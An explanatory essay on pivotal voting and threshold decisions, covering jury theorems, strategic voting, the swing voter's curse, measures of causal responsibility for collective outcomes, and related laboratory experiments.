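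A hypothetical village solar scheme costs each household 300 to join. It brings each member 1,000 if at least 60 percent of households join, and nothing otherwise. Households that stay out get no benefit, so no one can free-ride, unlike with the bridge. If everyone knows the rules exactly, everyone joining is an equilibrium, and so is no one joining.

Now suppose nobody knows the required share exactly. Each household has an estimate from its own engineer, usually within a percentage point of the truth. The requirement could be so low that one household is enough, or so high that the whole village is too few.

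A household whose estimate is clearly in the lowest range will join regardless of what the others do. One with a slightly higher estimate knows that many others probably have lower estimates and will join, so it joins too. This reasoning extends to higher and higher estimates. It also works down from the top. Households that think the target is impossible stay out, so those with slightly lower estimates stay out too.

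The two chains meet at a borderline household, where every household with a lower estimate joins and every household with a higher one stays out. The share that joins is therefore the share with lower estimates. Because the errors are random, the borderline household doesn't know where its estimate ranks in the village, so it should treat every share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely.

If the borderline estimate is 60 percent, the household sees a 40 percent chance that at least 60 percent will join. Its expected benefit is 400 and its cost is 300, so it is better off joining, and the borderline must be higher. At 75 percent the expected benefit is only 250, so the borderline must be lower. The two chains meet at 70 percent, where the expected benefit is exactly 300. When the true requirement is 60 percent, almost every household has an estimate below 70 percent and joins. When it is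 75 percent, almost no household joins, though each would gain 700 if they all did.

In general, when the noise is small, the group succeeds if the ratio of cost to benefit is less than 1 minus the required share. Two people can both be sure that the requirement is about 60 percent and still be unsure what the other thinks they think, and this uncertainty is enough to rule out one of the two equilibria.

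The selection depends on private information being much more precise than public information. If the village newspaper publishes a reliable figure that every household knows the others have read, both equilibria can return. The selection also depends on joining becoming more attractive as more people join. This condition fails for the bridge, where each extra payer beyond the threshold makes paying less worthwhile.

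The button vote does not fit the standard conditions either. Self-interested pressers don't need the method, because any doubt about blue's success favours red. For a presser who values strangers' lives, the gain from pressing blue comes at a single count of blue pressers instead of growing steadily with that count. But the borderline belief treats every share of blue pressers as equally likely, and under that belief the choice again depends on whether the presser values their own life more than a stranger's.

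## What can a voter learn from supposing that their vote is pivotal?

The five neighbours know what a footbridge is worth to them and are unsure only about one another. Jurors are also unsure whether the defendant is guilty. They may all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but each has only partial evidence. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if it is pivotal, so a careful juror asks how the others must have voted for it to be pivotal, and what can be inferred from those votes about the defendant's guilt.

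Voting guilty and voting innocent take the juror the same effort, so the better vote is whichever is better when the juror is pivotal, whether the chance of that is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published an argument for trusting majorities in 1785. In his model, one of two options is correct, and each voter independently has the same probability of voting for it. If that probability is above one half, adding voters makes a correct majority more likely, and its probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If it is below one half, adding voters makes a correct majority less likely. When each voter is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 78 percent of the time with three voters, 92 percent with 11 and more than 99.99 percent with 101.

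Most proofs of the theorem assume *sincere voting*, in which people vote for whichever option their own evidence favours. Austen-Smith and Banks found in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) that sincere voting by everyone can be irrational even when all the voters want the better option to win.

For example, three inspectors vote by majority on whether an old dam is cracked, and before testing they think a crack is as likely as not. Each runs a separate test that detects 90 percent of cracks but also gives a false alarm on 40 percent of sound dams. An inspector with a positive test puts the chance of a crack at 69 percent and, voting sincerely, votes to close the dam. If the other two also vote sincerely, the inspector's vote is pivotal only when their test results differ. The test rarely misses a crack, so one negative result outweighs two positive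 ones. The chance of a crack is then only 46 percent, so the inspector should vote to keep the dam open.

The group also does better if one inspector always votes to keep the dam open, since it is then right 82.5 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent if all three vote sincerely. When everyone wants the same result, the way of voting that serves the group best is always an equilibrium, because no voter could do better by switching without also improving the group's result. Condorcet's conclusion can therefore hold without his assumption about how people vote, but much depends on how many votes the rule requires.

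### Unanimous juries

Suppose a jury convicts only if every juror votes guilty, and otherwise acquits. Before any evidence is considered, the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Each juror has private evidence that is right 70 percent of the time. Each piece of evidence of guilt multiplies the odds of guilt by 7/3 (0.7/0.3), and each piece of evidence of innocence divides them by 7/3.

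In a jury of three, a juror with evidence of innocence initially puts the chance of guilt at 30 percent. If the other two vote sincerely, this juror is pivotal only when both have evidence of guilt. One of their two pieces of evidence cancels the juror's own, which leaves odds of guilt of 7 to 3, or a 70 percent chance. In a jury of twelve, a pivotal juror with evidence of innocence faces eleven colleagues with evidence of guilt. One piece of their evidence cancels the juror's own and ten remain, so the odds of guilt are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, and the chance of guilt is 99.98 percent.

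This juror should vote guilty. But if all jurors voted guilty regardless of their evidence, a juror would learn nothing from being pivotal, and one with evidence of innocence would again put the probability of guilt at 30 percent. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer studied an equilibrium between these extremes, in which jurors with evidence of guilt always vote guilty and jurors with evidence of innocence vote guilty just often enough that, if pivotal, they are indifferent between the two votes. If jurors want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than not, those with evidence of innocence vote guilty 31 percent of the time in a jury of three and 82 percent of the time in a jury of twelve.

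The table gives the resulting errors for a jury of twelve.

| Rule and way of voting | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, sincere voting | 1 in 1.9 million | 98.6% |
| Unanimity, equilibrium voting | 21% | 48% |
| Seven guilty votes of twelve, sincere voting (also an equilibrium) | 3.9% | 11.8% |

The first row matches Feddersen's remark in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* that naive voters under unanimity would almost always acquit the guilty. Strategic voters convict about half of the guilty, but they also convict a fifth of the innocent. Requiring only seven votes makes both mistakes much rarer. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that as juries grow, both errors shrink towards zero under any rule that requires a fixed share of the votes short of unanimity. Under unanimity, the errors in this example instead settle at about 23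 percent for convicting the innocent and 47 percent for acquitting the guilty.

Unanimity does less badly in this comparison if jurors demand stronger proof. If they want to convict only when guilt is at least 90 percent likely, a unanimous jury of twelve convicts about 0.5 percent of innocent defendants in equilibrium, compared with 0.9 percent if eight votes are enough. But it acquits 86 percent of the guilty, compared with 28 percent under the eight-vote rule. In a jury of 36 with the same standard, unanimity still convicts 0.5 percent of the innocent, while a rule requiring 20 votes convicts about 0.1 percent.

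The 99.98 percent figure also depends on the jurors having separate evidence, but real jurors sit through the same trial. If the other eleven all rely on one witness who is right 70 percent of the time, their agreement counts as a single piece of evidence. It cancels the twelfth juror's own evidence of innocence, so the chance of guilt is 50 percent.

### The swing voter's curse

Sometimes the pivotal case gives a voter a reason not to vote at all. Two club members must choose between venues A and B, and a coin toss settles a tie. One member knows which venue is better. The other is 90 percent confident that it is A. If the second member abstains, the club always chooses correctly. If the second member votes for A, the club chooses correctly whenever A is better and half the time when B is better, or 95 percent of the time overall. The second member's vote can change the result only when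 it opposes the better-informed member's vote.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer called this problem *The Swing Voter's Curse* in a 1996 paper. According to a passage quoted in *What is the swing voter's curse in voting theory*, uninformed voters do better to abstain even if they are almost certain which candidate is best, because their vote can only swing the election against the informed voters' choice.

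The argument also applies to people who know only a little. An expert who is right 90 percent of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two others who are each right 60 percent of the time, because that majority is right only 79 percent of the time. But a majority of 101 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, independently of one another, is right about 98 percent of the time, so it would be a mistake for all of them to leave the choice to the expert.

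The advice changes if the club has a third member, a partisan who always votes for A. The uncertain member should then vote for B, despite thinking that A is probably better. This cancels the partisan's vote and lets the informed member decide, so the club always chooses correctly. If the uncertain member abstained, the vote would tie whenever B was better, and a coin toss would decide.

Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey tested these predictions in the laboratory, varying the share of partisans and the players' prior beliefs about which option was better. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) reports that uninformed players adjusted their votes as if they understood the curse, though not completely. Turnout, margins of victory and the accuracy of the result closely followed the theory. *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* describes their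 experiments with bigger groups, in which abstention was substantial and uninformed players voted against the partisans more often as the partisan imbalance grew. These groups used their information efficiently when there was no imbalance, but did worse than the theory predicts when there was one.

### Juries in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave each player private evidence, then had groups of three or six decide between two options by majority or unanimity. Under unanimity, a large fraction of players voted for the equivalent of conviction despite evidence of innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. Players did not do this under majority rule.

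The theory fits larger juries less well. Anderson, Holt, Sieberg and colleagues (2022) tested juries of twelve in *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts*. A die roll selected a red cup ("guilty") or a blue cup ("innocent"), and each player privately drew a ball that had a three-in-four chance of matching the cup's colour. Each player earned $4 for a correct verdict, $2 if the jury acquitted a guilty defendant and nothing if it convicted an innocent one. In equilibrium under unanimity, players with evidence of innocence vote guilty 72 percent of the time.

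| Share of guilty votes | Equilibrium | All vote at once | Vote in turn, seeing earlier votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, evidence of innocence | 72% | 19% | 56% |
| Unanimity, evidence of guilt | 100% | 78% | 97% |
| Ten of twelve needed, evidence of innocence | 39% | 15% | 35% |
| Ten of twelve needed, evidence of guilt | 100% | 80% | 93% |

When players voted at the same time under unanimity, they convicted nobody in 60 trials, although 21 of the defendants were guilty. When they voted in turn, they convicted 17 of 52 guilty defendants and 4 of 48 innocent ones.

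Dekel and Piccione, whose theoretical work Anderson and colleagues quote, showed that voting in turn need not change anything for perfect reasoners, because later voters who already vote as though their vote were pivotal gain nothing from watching earlier ones. The actual players gained a great deal from watching. Under unanimity, when the earlier votes were strong enough to outweigh a player's evidence of innocence, players voted guilty 87 times out of 105. A juror who has watched eleven people vote guilty does not have to imagine being pivotal, because their vote now decides the verdict.

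Majority rule with a veto may avoid some of these difficulties. In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) found that it did better than unanimity, as the theory predicts. Under unanimity, a juror with weak evidence of innocence cannot vote innocent without blocking a conviction. With a separate veto, the juror can vote innocent and still let the majority decide.

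### Do people reason about the pivotal case?

Players can vote as the theory predicts for other reasons. When a single innocent vote frees the defendant, some people may vote guilty because they do not want to be the one who decides. People may also leave a choice to better-informed people out of social habit. A player with unusual beliefs about the others could have a good reason for almost any vote.

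Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, removed these complications by replacing the other voters with computers. One ball is drawn at random from a jar of ten, some red and some blue. The player votes for red or blue without seeing the ball, and two computers that can see it also vote. The player earns $2 if the majority picks the ball's colour. The player knows how many balls of each colour the jar contains and the rule the computers follow. If the ball is red, both vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with a stated probability and red otherwise.

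The player's vote matters only if the computers disagree, which can happen only if the ball is blue, so the player should always vote blue. Suppose seven of the ten balls are red and each computer independently recognises a blue ball half the time. The player then wins 92.5 percent of the time by voting blue and 77.5 percent of the time by voting red, even though the ball is probably red.

According to the 2012 working paper on the experiment, 79 percent of players still failed to vote this way after many rounds. When players learned the result after each round, 50 percent failed. Another group saw the computers' votes before choosing, and only 22 percent of them failed to infer that a disagreement meant a blue ball. The players who had succeeded then had to vote without seeing the computers' votes, and 79 percent of them failed to draw the same inference from votes they had to imagine.

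People can make this mistake even when no one has private information. In another version, the computers voted without regard to the ball's colour, and the player won if at least one of the three votes matched it. The computers' rules guaranteed at least one red vote, so a player who voted blue would always win, but 65 percent of players did not work this out.

Confusion about the rules probably doesn't explain this. According to the study's online appendix, about 90 percent of players who were paid for correct answers passed a test of the instructions. In a simpler version, with the same jar and computer rules in every round, the share of players who voted correctly in every remaining round rose from about 10 percent to only 49 percent by round 40. Most players who voted incorrectly followed the more common colour in the jar, the colour the computers were more likely to choose, or a mixture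 of the two.

The same difficulty appears outside voting. People often bid too much in auctions for items of uncertain value because they forget that they will win only if everyone else bid less, which suggests that the item is worth less than they thought. Esponda and Vespa (2024), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, studied overbidding and other anomalies in tasks where a choice matters only in some cases. They found that people chose differently when the task directed them to those cases, and that this difference accounted for much of the problem. In an experiment on belief updating, Aina, Amelio and Bruett found that people treat imagined evidence as less informative than evidence they have seen.

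### Differences in values

A voter can learn something from supposing that their vote is pivotal only if the other votes carry information about which outcome that voter would prefer. In a referendum on a road toll, drivers may vote against it to avoid paying, and people who live beside the road may vote for it to reduce traffic. If each side knows exactly how the toll would affect it, a tie among the other voters gives a driver no reason to reconsider. Meir and Ghalme model an electorate of this kind. In their model, a voter's own preference reveals nothing about anyone else's, and voting for the less-preferred candidate is never sensible, so voters decide only whether to vote.

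Many elections combine the two situations. Voters may disagree about taxes but share a wish to avoid a recession, without knowing which candidate is more likely to cause one. A tie then provides some information about the candidates' likely effects on the economy, but this information is hard to separate from the voters' differences in taste.

The method also fails when a choice has consequences outside the pivotal case. In the button vote, pressing blue saves 4 billion lives in the pivotal case but kills the presser if blue loses anyway, so considering only the pivotal case cannot settle the choice. Supposing that their vote is pivotal also gives the presser no information they need, since everyone already knows what each result would mean. Imagining a tie does not imply that one's own press is a sign of how others will press.

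### Mistrials and deliberation

In the unanimity model above, one innocent vote acquits the defendant. In many real courts, a divided jury leads to a mistrial, and the prosecution can retry the case. A juror is then pivotal both when all the others vote guilty and when all the others vote innocent.

This makes sincere voting rational in the jury of three. When a juror has evidence of innocence, there is a 21 percent chance that both of the others have evidence of guilt, and a 37 percent chance that both have evidence of innocence. Her vote is pivotal in these two cases. If each mistrial leads to a new jury that votes sincerely, until a jury agrees, then voting innocent in these cases leads to the right verdict 93 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for voting guilty. The final verdict under unanimity is right 93 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for a single majority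 vote, though 63 percent of trials end without a verdict.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 1997) analyses mistrials and communication between jurors. In each case, sincere voting is an equilibrium under certain general conditions, and under those conditions unanimity does better than any other voting rule.

Discussion helps because jurors who share their evidence do not need to guess what the others know. Twelve jurors who honestly report their evidence, and who all want to convict when guilt is more likely than not, can agree on a verdict and vote for it together. Their error rates are then 3.9 and 11.8 percent, the same as under the seven-vote rule in the table, even though the court requires unanimity.

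Jurors have less reason to be honest with each other if they disagree about how much proof a conviction needs. Suppose two jurors in a jury of three want to be 90 percent sure, while the third would convict at anything above 50 percent. The third has evidence of innocence. If the other two have evidence of guilt and all three are honest, they put the chance of guilt at 70 percent, and the first two refuse to convict. If the third juror claims to have evidence of guilt as well, the other two put the chance at 93 percent and vote guilty. The lie changes the verdict only when both of the others have evidence of guilt, and in that case the third juror wants a conviction.

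## Can anyone say whose choice decided the outcome?

Once a vote is over and the turnout is known, people often want to know who decided the result. When everyone chose separately and at the same time, the answer is almost never one person, even if the margin was a single vote.

### Why there is no single deciding contributor

Suppose the outcome needs *k* contributions, and *T* of the *n* people contribute. A contributor was pivotal exactly when the other *T* − 1 contributions fell one short of *k*, so that *T* = *k*. Someone who held back could have changed the result exactly when *T* = *k* − 1. Each condition is the same for everyone who made the same choice, so if one contributor was pivotal, all of them were.

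| Total number of contributors | Who was pivotal | Footbridge that needs three of five neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| *k* − 2 or fewer | Nobody | None or one pays, and no single payment could rescue the bridge |
| Exactly *k* − 1 | Every non-contributor | Two pay, and each of the other three could have added the missing payment |
| Exactly *k* | Every contributor | Three pay, and the bridge would have failed without any one of them |
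| More than *k* | Nobody | Four or five pay, and any one of them could have kept the money |

The number of pivotal people is therefore always 0, *k* or *n* − *k* + 1. Exactly one person can be pivotal only when one contribution is enough and one person makes it, like the only driver who reports a broken traffic signal, or when everybody must contribute and one person holds back, like the juror who blocks a unanimous verdict.

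In the button vote, if exactly 4,000,000,001 people press blue, each of them can truthfully say that the other 4 billion would have died without their press. If one fewer presses blue, 4 billion people die, and each of the 4 billion red pressers could have saved them all.

The proof assumes that every contribution counts the same. Suppose a bridge costs 100, one neighbour gives 90 and three others give 5 each. The total is 105, so any one of the small donors could have kept their money and the bridge would still have been funded. Only the large donor was pivotal.

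### What hides a one-vote margin

In 1910, a New York congressional race was decided by one vote. If the count was right, each of the 20,685 people who voted for the winner was pivotal, but the ballot was secret, so nobody could list them.

The count may also have been wrong. Suppose officials misread one ballot in 10,000 in a referendum with 10 million voters, and their mistakes favour neither side. They make about 1,000 mistakes. These mostly cancel out, but they typically leave the yes total off by about 32 votes. The chance that the total is exactly right is about 1 in 80, so an official margin of one vote is very weak evidence that the true margin was one vote.

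Some people try to single out the deciding voters by the order in which officials count ballots. The political theorist Richard Tuck does this in *Free Riding* (2008), which Geoffrey Brennan and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord discuss in *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (2014). Tuck observes that once one candidate's pile of counted ballots reaches a majority, those ballots have elected the candidate. If officials recount, the ballots that first make up a majority in the recount then count as the ones that elected the candidate.

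This makes the cause of the result depend on the order in which a clerk counted the ballots after voting had ended. Voters did nothing to influence that order, and any other order would have produced the same winner.

### When people vote in turn

Order can matter when people vote one after another and see the earlier votes. Suppose 101 legislators vote aloud on a bill that needs 51 votes, and it passes 60 to 41. Everyone can name the legislator who gave the 51st yes. The game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik wrote in 1954 that in such a vote the member who completes the majority "is given credit for having passed it".

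But the legislator who completes a majority may not be necessary for it. Nine more legislators voted yes after the 51st, so if the 51st had voted no, one of the nine would probably have completed the majority instead. If the bill had passed by 51 to 50, the first legislator to vote yes would have been as necessary as the last.

Voting in turn changes what people know and what they can influence. A legislator who votes last when the others are tied knows that their vote decides the bill, which no voter in a secret ballot can know. An early vote can also influence later ones. In that case the votes are not causally independent, and the effect of the early vote includes whatever it leads other people to do.

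Institutions can choose to ignore the order in which people vote. According to Brennan and Sayre-McCord, the philosopher Alvin Goldman points out that the US Congress completes a roll call even when the result is already clear, because no vote officially registers until everyone has voted. Under that convention, a late yes has the same standing as an early one.

### Four measures of one voter's part

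Lawyers, computer scientists and game theorists have developed several ways to describe one person's part in a joint result. These methods give different answers for the same election because they measure different things. We can compare a 51–50 result with a 60–41 result on a proposal that needs 51 of 101 votes.

Under *simple counterfactual dependence*, which lawyers know as the "but-for" test, a vote is a cause of the result if the result would have been different without it. At 51–50, each of the 51 winning votes is a cause. At 60–41, no single vote is a cause, even though the votes alone produced the result.

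The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a remedy, the *NESS test*, in a 1985 article that Wikisum's *Causation in tort law* summarises. Under this test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. At 60–41, any 51 of the 60 yes votes are sufficient to win, and each is necessary within that group because the other 50 would not be enough. Every yes voter belongs to some such group, so all 60 are causes. The test distinguishes people who played a part from people who did not, but every winning voter is a cause whether the vote is 51–50 or 101–0.

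In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004) defined a person's *degree of responsibility* for a result as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the result depend on that person's choice. In a 51–50 vote, no other changes are needed, so *N* is 0 and each winning voter has a degree of 1. In a 60–41 vote, nine of the other yes voters would have to switch to make it 51–50, so each yes voter has a degree of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern give the examples of an 11–0 vote, where the degree is 1/6, and a 1001–0 vote, where it is 1/501.

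The winning voters' degrees of responsibility add up to 51 in a 51–50 vote and to 6 in a 60–41 vote, so they are not shares of a fixed total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that a degree of responsibility lies between 0 and 1 but does not behave like a probability.

The voters' *Shapley–Shubik indices* add up to 1. A voter's index is the chance that they would complete the majority if everyone lined up in a random order and voted yes one by one until the measure passed. With 101 equal voters, each has an index of 1/101, whatever the result and even if they voted no. The index measures the power a voting rule gives each person before the vote, so it can't be used to determine who was responsible for a particular outcome.

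| Measure | What it measures | Winning voter at 51–50 | Winning voter at 60–41 | Losing voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual dependence | Whether the result would have changed without this vote | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| NESS test | Whether this vote belongs to a group of votes just large enough to win | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | How close the result came to depending on this vote | 1 | 1/10 | 0 |
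| Shapley–Shubik index | How much power the rule gives this voter | 1/101 | 1/101 | 1/101 |

The index is most useful when votes are unequal. If three shareholders hold 50, 49 and 1 percent of a company and a motion needs 51 percent, the first completes the majority in four of the six possible voting orders, and the other two do so in one each. The index therefore assigns the second and third shareholders equal power, although the second has 49 times as many shares.

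Chockler and Halpern also handle cases in which one cause takes effect before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so the but-for test wrongly implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause. Chockler and Halpern count Suzy as the only cause, because Billy's rock never hit the bottle. They give her a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one change (Billy not throwing) would have made the result depend on her. In a simultaneous secret ballot, no vote takes effect before another, so the measure treats all the winning voters alike.

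They define *blame* separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected when acting. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Blame in this sense differs from the chance of being pivotal because it also counts cases where the person's choice was only close to pivotal. If a yes voter in a referendum with 10 million others thinks every yes share from 40 to 60 percent is equally likely, their chance of being pivotal is 1 in 2 million. Their degree of blame for a yes result is about 14 times higher, or 1 in 140,000. Chockler and Halpern leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, so neither number is enough to determine whether someone acted wrongly.

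The button vote illustrates what a purely causal measure can miss. If 3 billion people press blue and die, each red presser has a degree of responsibility of about one billionth for blue's defeat. But each victim would have lived by pressing red, so under the but-for test, the victim's own choice caused their death and none of the 5 billion red pressers' individual choices did.

### Acts that harm together

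Moral philosophers have looked for a way to hold people responsible for what they do together without crediting any single act with an effect it did not have. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argues against dividing the result equally among the participants. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped by rising water, and four people can save them by standing on a platform. Four people are ready to do this, and a fifth could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If the fifth joins them, each person's share is 20 lives, which is more than ten, but the miners would have been saved anyway and the ten others die.

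Parfit therefore measures the benefit of an act by comparing what happens with what would have happened otherwise. This gives the right answer about the miners but causes a problem in other cases. If X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither shot makes him worse off, given the other. Yet both people plainly act wrongly. Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

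This principle needs a limit on who belongs to the group. If X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the man would have lived, but Astaire did not kill him. Parfit therefore says that the people who together cause a harm or benefit are the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently.

That limit does little to identify whose votes decided an election. In a 60–41 vote, at least ten yes voters would have had to switch together to reverse the result, and there are about 75 billion possible groups of ten. Each yes voter belongs to some of these groups but not all of them, so the principle can include all 60 voters but cannot single out any of them. The minimum of ten is also why each yes voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/10. Parfit noticed the same problem of singling people out when five people stand on a platform that needs four.

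Some philosophers suspect that the principle brings back the idea that Parfit had rejected. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* recounts Ben Eggleston's argument that the principle commits Parfit to treating mere participation as morally important, the idea that led the fifth rescuer to the wrong platform. The article instead defends a reading on which an act can be wrong because it belongs to a harmful set, without giving any worth to participation as such.

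Parfit later gave up the principle. He had called it an error to ignore sets of acts, but in his draft *What We Together Do* (1988) he wrote that "the mistake was mine". He argued that people should decide by the expected goodness of their own acts, given their evidence, because only individuals make decisions and deserve blame.

The draft also notes that neither shooter could easily be sure that the other's bullet would kill. If X thinks that Y is 90 percent likely to hit the target, holding fire gives the man a 10 percent chance of living, so firing is wrong on X's own evidence. An ordinary expected-value calculation can therefore condemn most real cases of this kind, as it did for voters and shoppers. It doesn't condemn firing if X is certain that Y's bullet will kill. In that case the earlier principle still seems to explain part of what is wrong with firing, unless the wrong lies in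 X's wish to kill.

### Voters as partial causes

Goldman and Tuck use a version of the sufficient-set idea to argue that people have reason to vote even when the result is not close. Tuck's example is a police officer who shoots a robber whom a colleague would otherwise have shot. The first officer still killed the robber, even though the shot was not necessary. In the same way, a vote can help cause a victory that would have happened anyway.

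Goldman and Tuck disagree about which votes count as causes. Goldman says a vote is a partial cause if it belongs to any group just large enough to win, so everyone who votes for the winner is a partial cause, even in a landslide. Tuck counts only the votes in the group that actually settled the election. Brennan and Sayre-McCord put the chance that a vote for the winner is in that group at (*M* − *N* + 1)/*N*, where *M* is the number of votes cast and *N* the number for the winner. In a 60–41 vote, this is 42/60, or 70 percent, because 42 votes are enough to beat the other side's 41. If the group has to make up a majority of all 101 votes, as Tuck's story about election night suggests, the chance is 51/60, or 85 percent.

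Either figure is far higher than the chance of being pivotal, but Brennan and Sayre-McCord argue that the chance of being one of the causes of victory is a bad guide to action. Suppose a good candidate is expected to win with 60 percent of the vote, and a supporter could help the community by leaving town on election day. The supporter should go, because the candidate will almost certainly win anyway. But the supporter's high chance of being one of the causes of victory would be a reason to stay.

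Their second example resembles Parfit's miners case. Seven coastguards receive two distress calls, one from a ship with 140 people aboard and the other from a boat with one. The large rescue vessel needs six crew and the small one needs one. Any coastguard who wants to be among the causes of the 140 people's rescue has a reason to board the large vessel. If all seven do, the person in the boat drowns.

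People who want to help cause a victory also have a reason to vote for whoever is likely to win, since nobody can help cause a victory that does not happen. Tuck accepts part of this, holding that voting is rational only if one's candidate is likely to get enough votes. In *Tuck on the Rationality of Voting*, Jason Brennan separates people who want to be responsible for a good result from people who only want it to occur. Tuck's argument can sometimes give the first group a reason to vote, but it gives the second group none. *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions*, a 2015 blog post on Goldman's argument, likewise grants that every vote for the winner helps cause the victory but questions whether an unnecessary contribution matters.

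Goldman's idea still has defenders. In *A New Solution to the Rational Voter Paradox*, Mladenović and Vasić (2024) use it to argue for voting. *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?* combines Parfit's sets with Wright's test to argue that individual citizens are responsible as members of a group that made a difference.

The idea is more convincing as an account of responsibility after the event. Brennan and Sayre-McCord consider someone who voted for Hitler in July 1932 and pleads that the result would have been the same without that vote. Few people would accept this excuse because, in Brennan and Sayre-McCord's view, choosing to support Hitler was blameworthy whether or not the vote belonged to any particular group of causes. On that view, someone who voted for Hitler in a district that Hitler lost is not excused either.

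### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky thinks an act can contribute to an outcome without being pivotal, while still doing more than joining in. Nefsky argues that appeals to fairness or participation do not address the real problem in these cases, which is that the individual act seems to do nothing to prevent the harm.

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a Hillary Clinton supporter who thinks her vote is real progress towards a Clinton victory, though it will not make the difference. When someone challenges this view, she gives other reasons for voting, such as duty or expressing support. Nefsky thinks her original view was right.

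On Nefsky's account, an act helps to bring about an outcome if it is part of what causes the outcome and if, when it is done, the outcome might still fail to occur for lack of such acts. In a secret ballot that ends 60–41, all 60 yes voters helped if the measure could still have failed for lack of yes votes when they voted. A legislator who votes yes after 51 others already have does not help. Nor does a seventh coastguard who boards the large vessel when the six others are certain to crew it. Nefsky's account therefore avoids the bad advice that follows from counting every member of a group as a cause.

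In most threshold decisions, Nefsky's account and an expected-value calculation give the same answer. If an outcome might fail for lack of contributions, there is usually some chance that it will fail by exactly one, and that chance gives a reason to contribute. They give different answers for a voter who is sure that the yes share will be either between 40 and 45 percent or between 55 and 60 percent. This voter has no chance of being pivotal, but the measure might fail for lack of yes votes, so a yes vote could still help in Nefsky's sense.

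It is hard to say why that voter should bother. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, disputes that Nefsky has solved the problem, and this example suggests why, because helping here leaves every possible result unchanged. Nefsky's account may do better where there is no threshold. Parfit imagines many altruists who each pour a pint of water into a cart that will serve an equally large number of thirsty men. Nobody can notice the difference one pint makes, but all the pints together relieve the men's thirst.

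### Excuses in the laboratory

People may feel freer to do harm when others could do it without them. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* by offering 252 participants in Bonn €10 to agree to the killing of healthy young mice. Participants first watched a video of mice being gassed. Of the 124 who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0 percent took the money.

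The other 128 decided in groups of eight, all at once. Each could take €10, and if even one of them did, all eight of the group's mice died. The share taking the money rose to 58.6 percent, and every mouse in every group died. (The laboratory would otherwise have killed all the mice as surplus, as participants learned afterwards.)

A group member who refuses saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse. At the observed refusal rate, the chance of that is about 0.2 percent, but about half of the participants put it above 10 percent. Participants who thought the chance was lower took the money more often. From these beliefs, Falk and colleagues estimated that only about 9 percent would have agreed to kill eight mice if deciding alone. Among participants who were certain that they could not save the mice, 17.9 percent still refused.

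A second experiment replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. People who decided alone chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for the charity, and 39.7 percent took the €10. In groups of eight, where one person taking the €10 cancelled the group's whole €120 donation, 58.3 percent took it, and no group donated anything. When the same groups chose again, the share rose to 70.8 percent, while the share among people deciding alone hardly changed.

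In another version, participants chose in turn and could see their group's earlier choices. Once someone had destroyed the donation, 145 of the 153 people who chose later took the money too. Only two groups in 30 kept their donation intact.

These results are strong evidence that people respond to their chance of being pivotal, but weaker evidence that groups make them feel less guilty. Someone who cares about mice as much in a group as alone could still take the €10 because refusing would almost certainly save no mice. The stakes also rise from one mouse to eight in the group, which should make people more reluctant to kill, so the rise from 46.0 to 58.6 percent probably understates the effect.

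Blame from other people is easier to measure. In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014) put 144 participants into groups of three voters and three receivers. The voters voted one after another, and the majority decided whether everyone got 5 points or the voters got 9 each and the receivers 1 each. A receiver could then pay one point to take up to seven points from the voters. Receivers stated in advance what they would do after every possible sequence of votes.

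When the unequal split won, the voter who completed the majority lost 2.12 points on average. Another voter who had chosen it while the result was still open lost 1.72, one who chose it after the other two had decided the result lost 0.86, and one who voted for the equal split lost 0.15.

None of the causal measures for a 2–1 vote accounts for the extra punishment of the voter who completed the majority. Both winning votes were necessary, so each of those voters was a cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. Yet receivers took about 2.4 points from a last voter who broke a tie and between 1.7 and 1.8 from the earlier voter who had made the same choice. When the first two voters both chose the unequal split, the difference in points taken from them was small enough to be due to chance.

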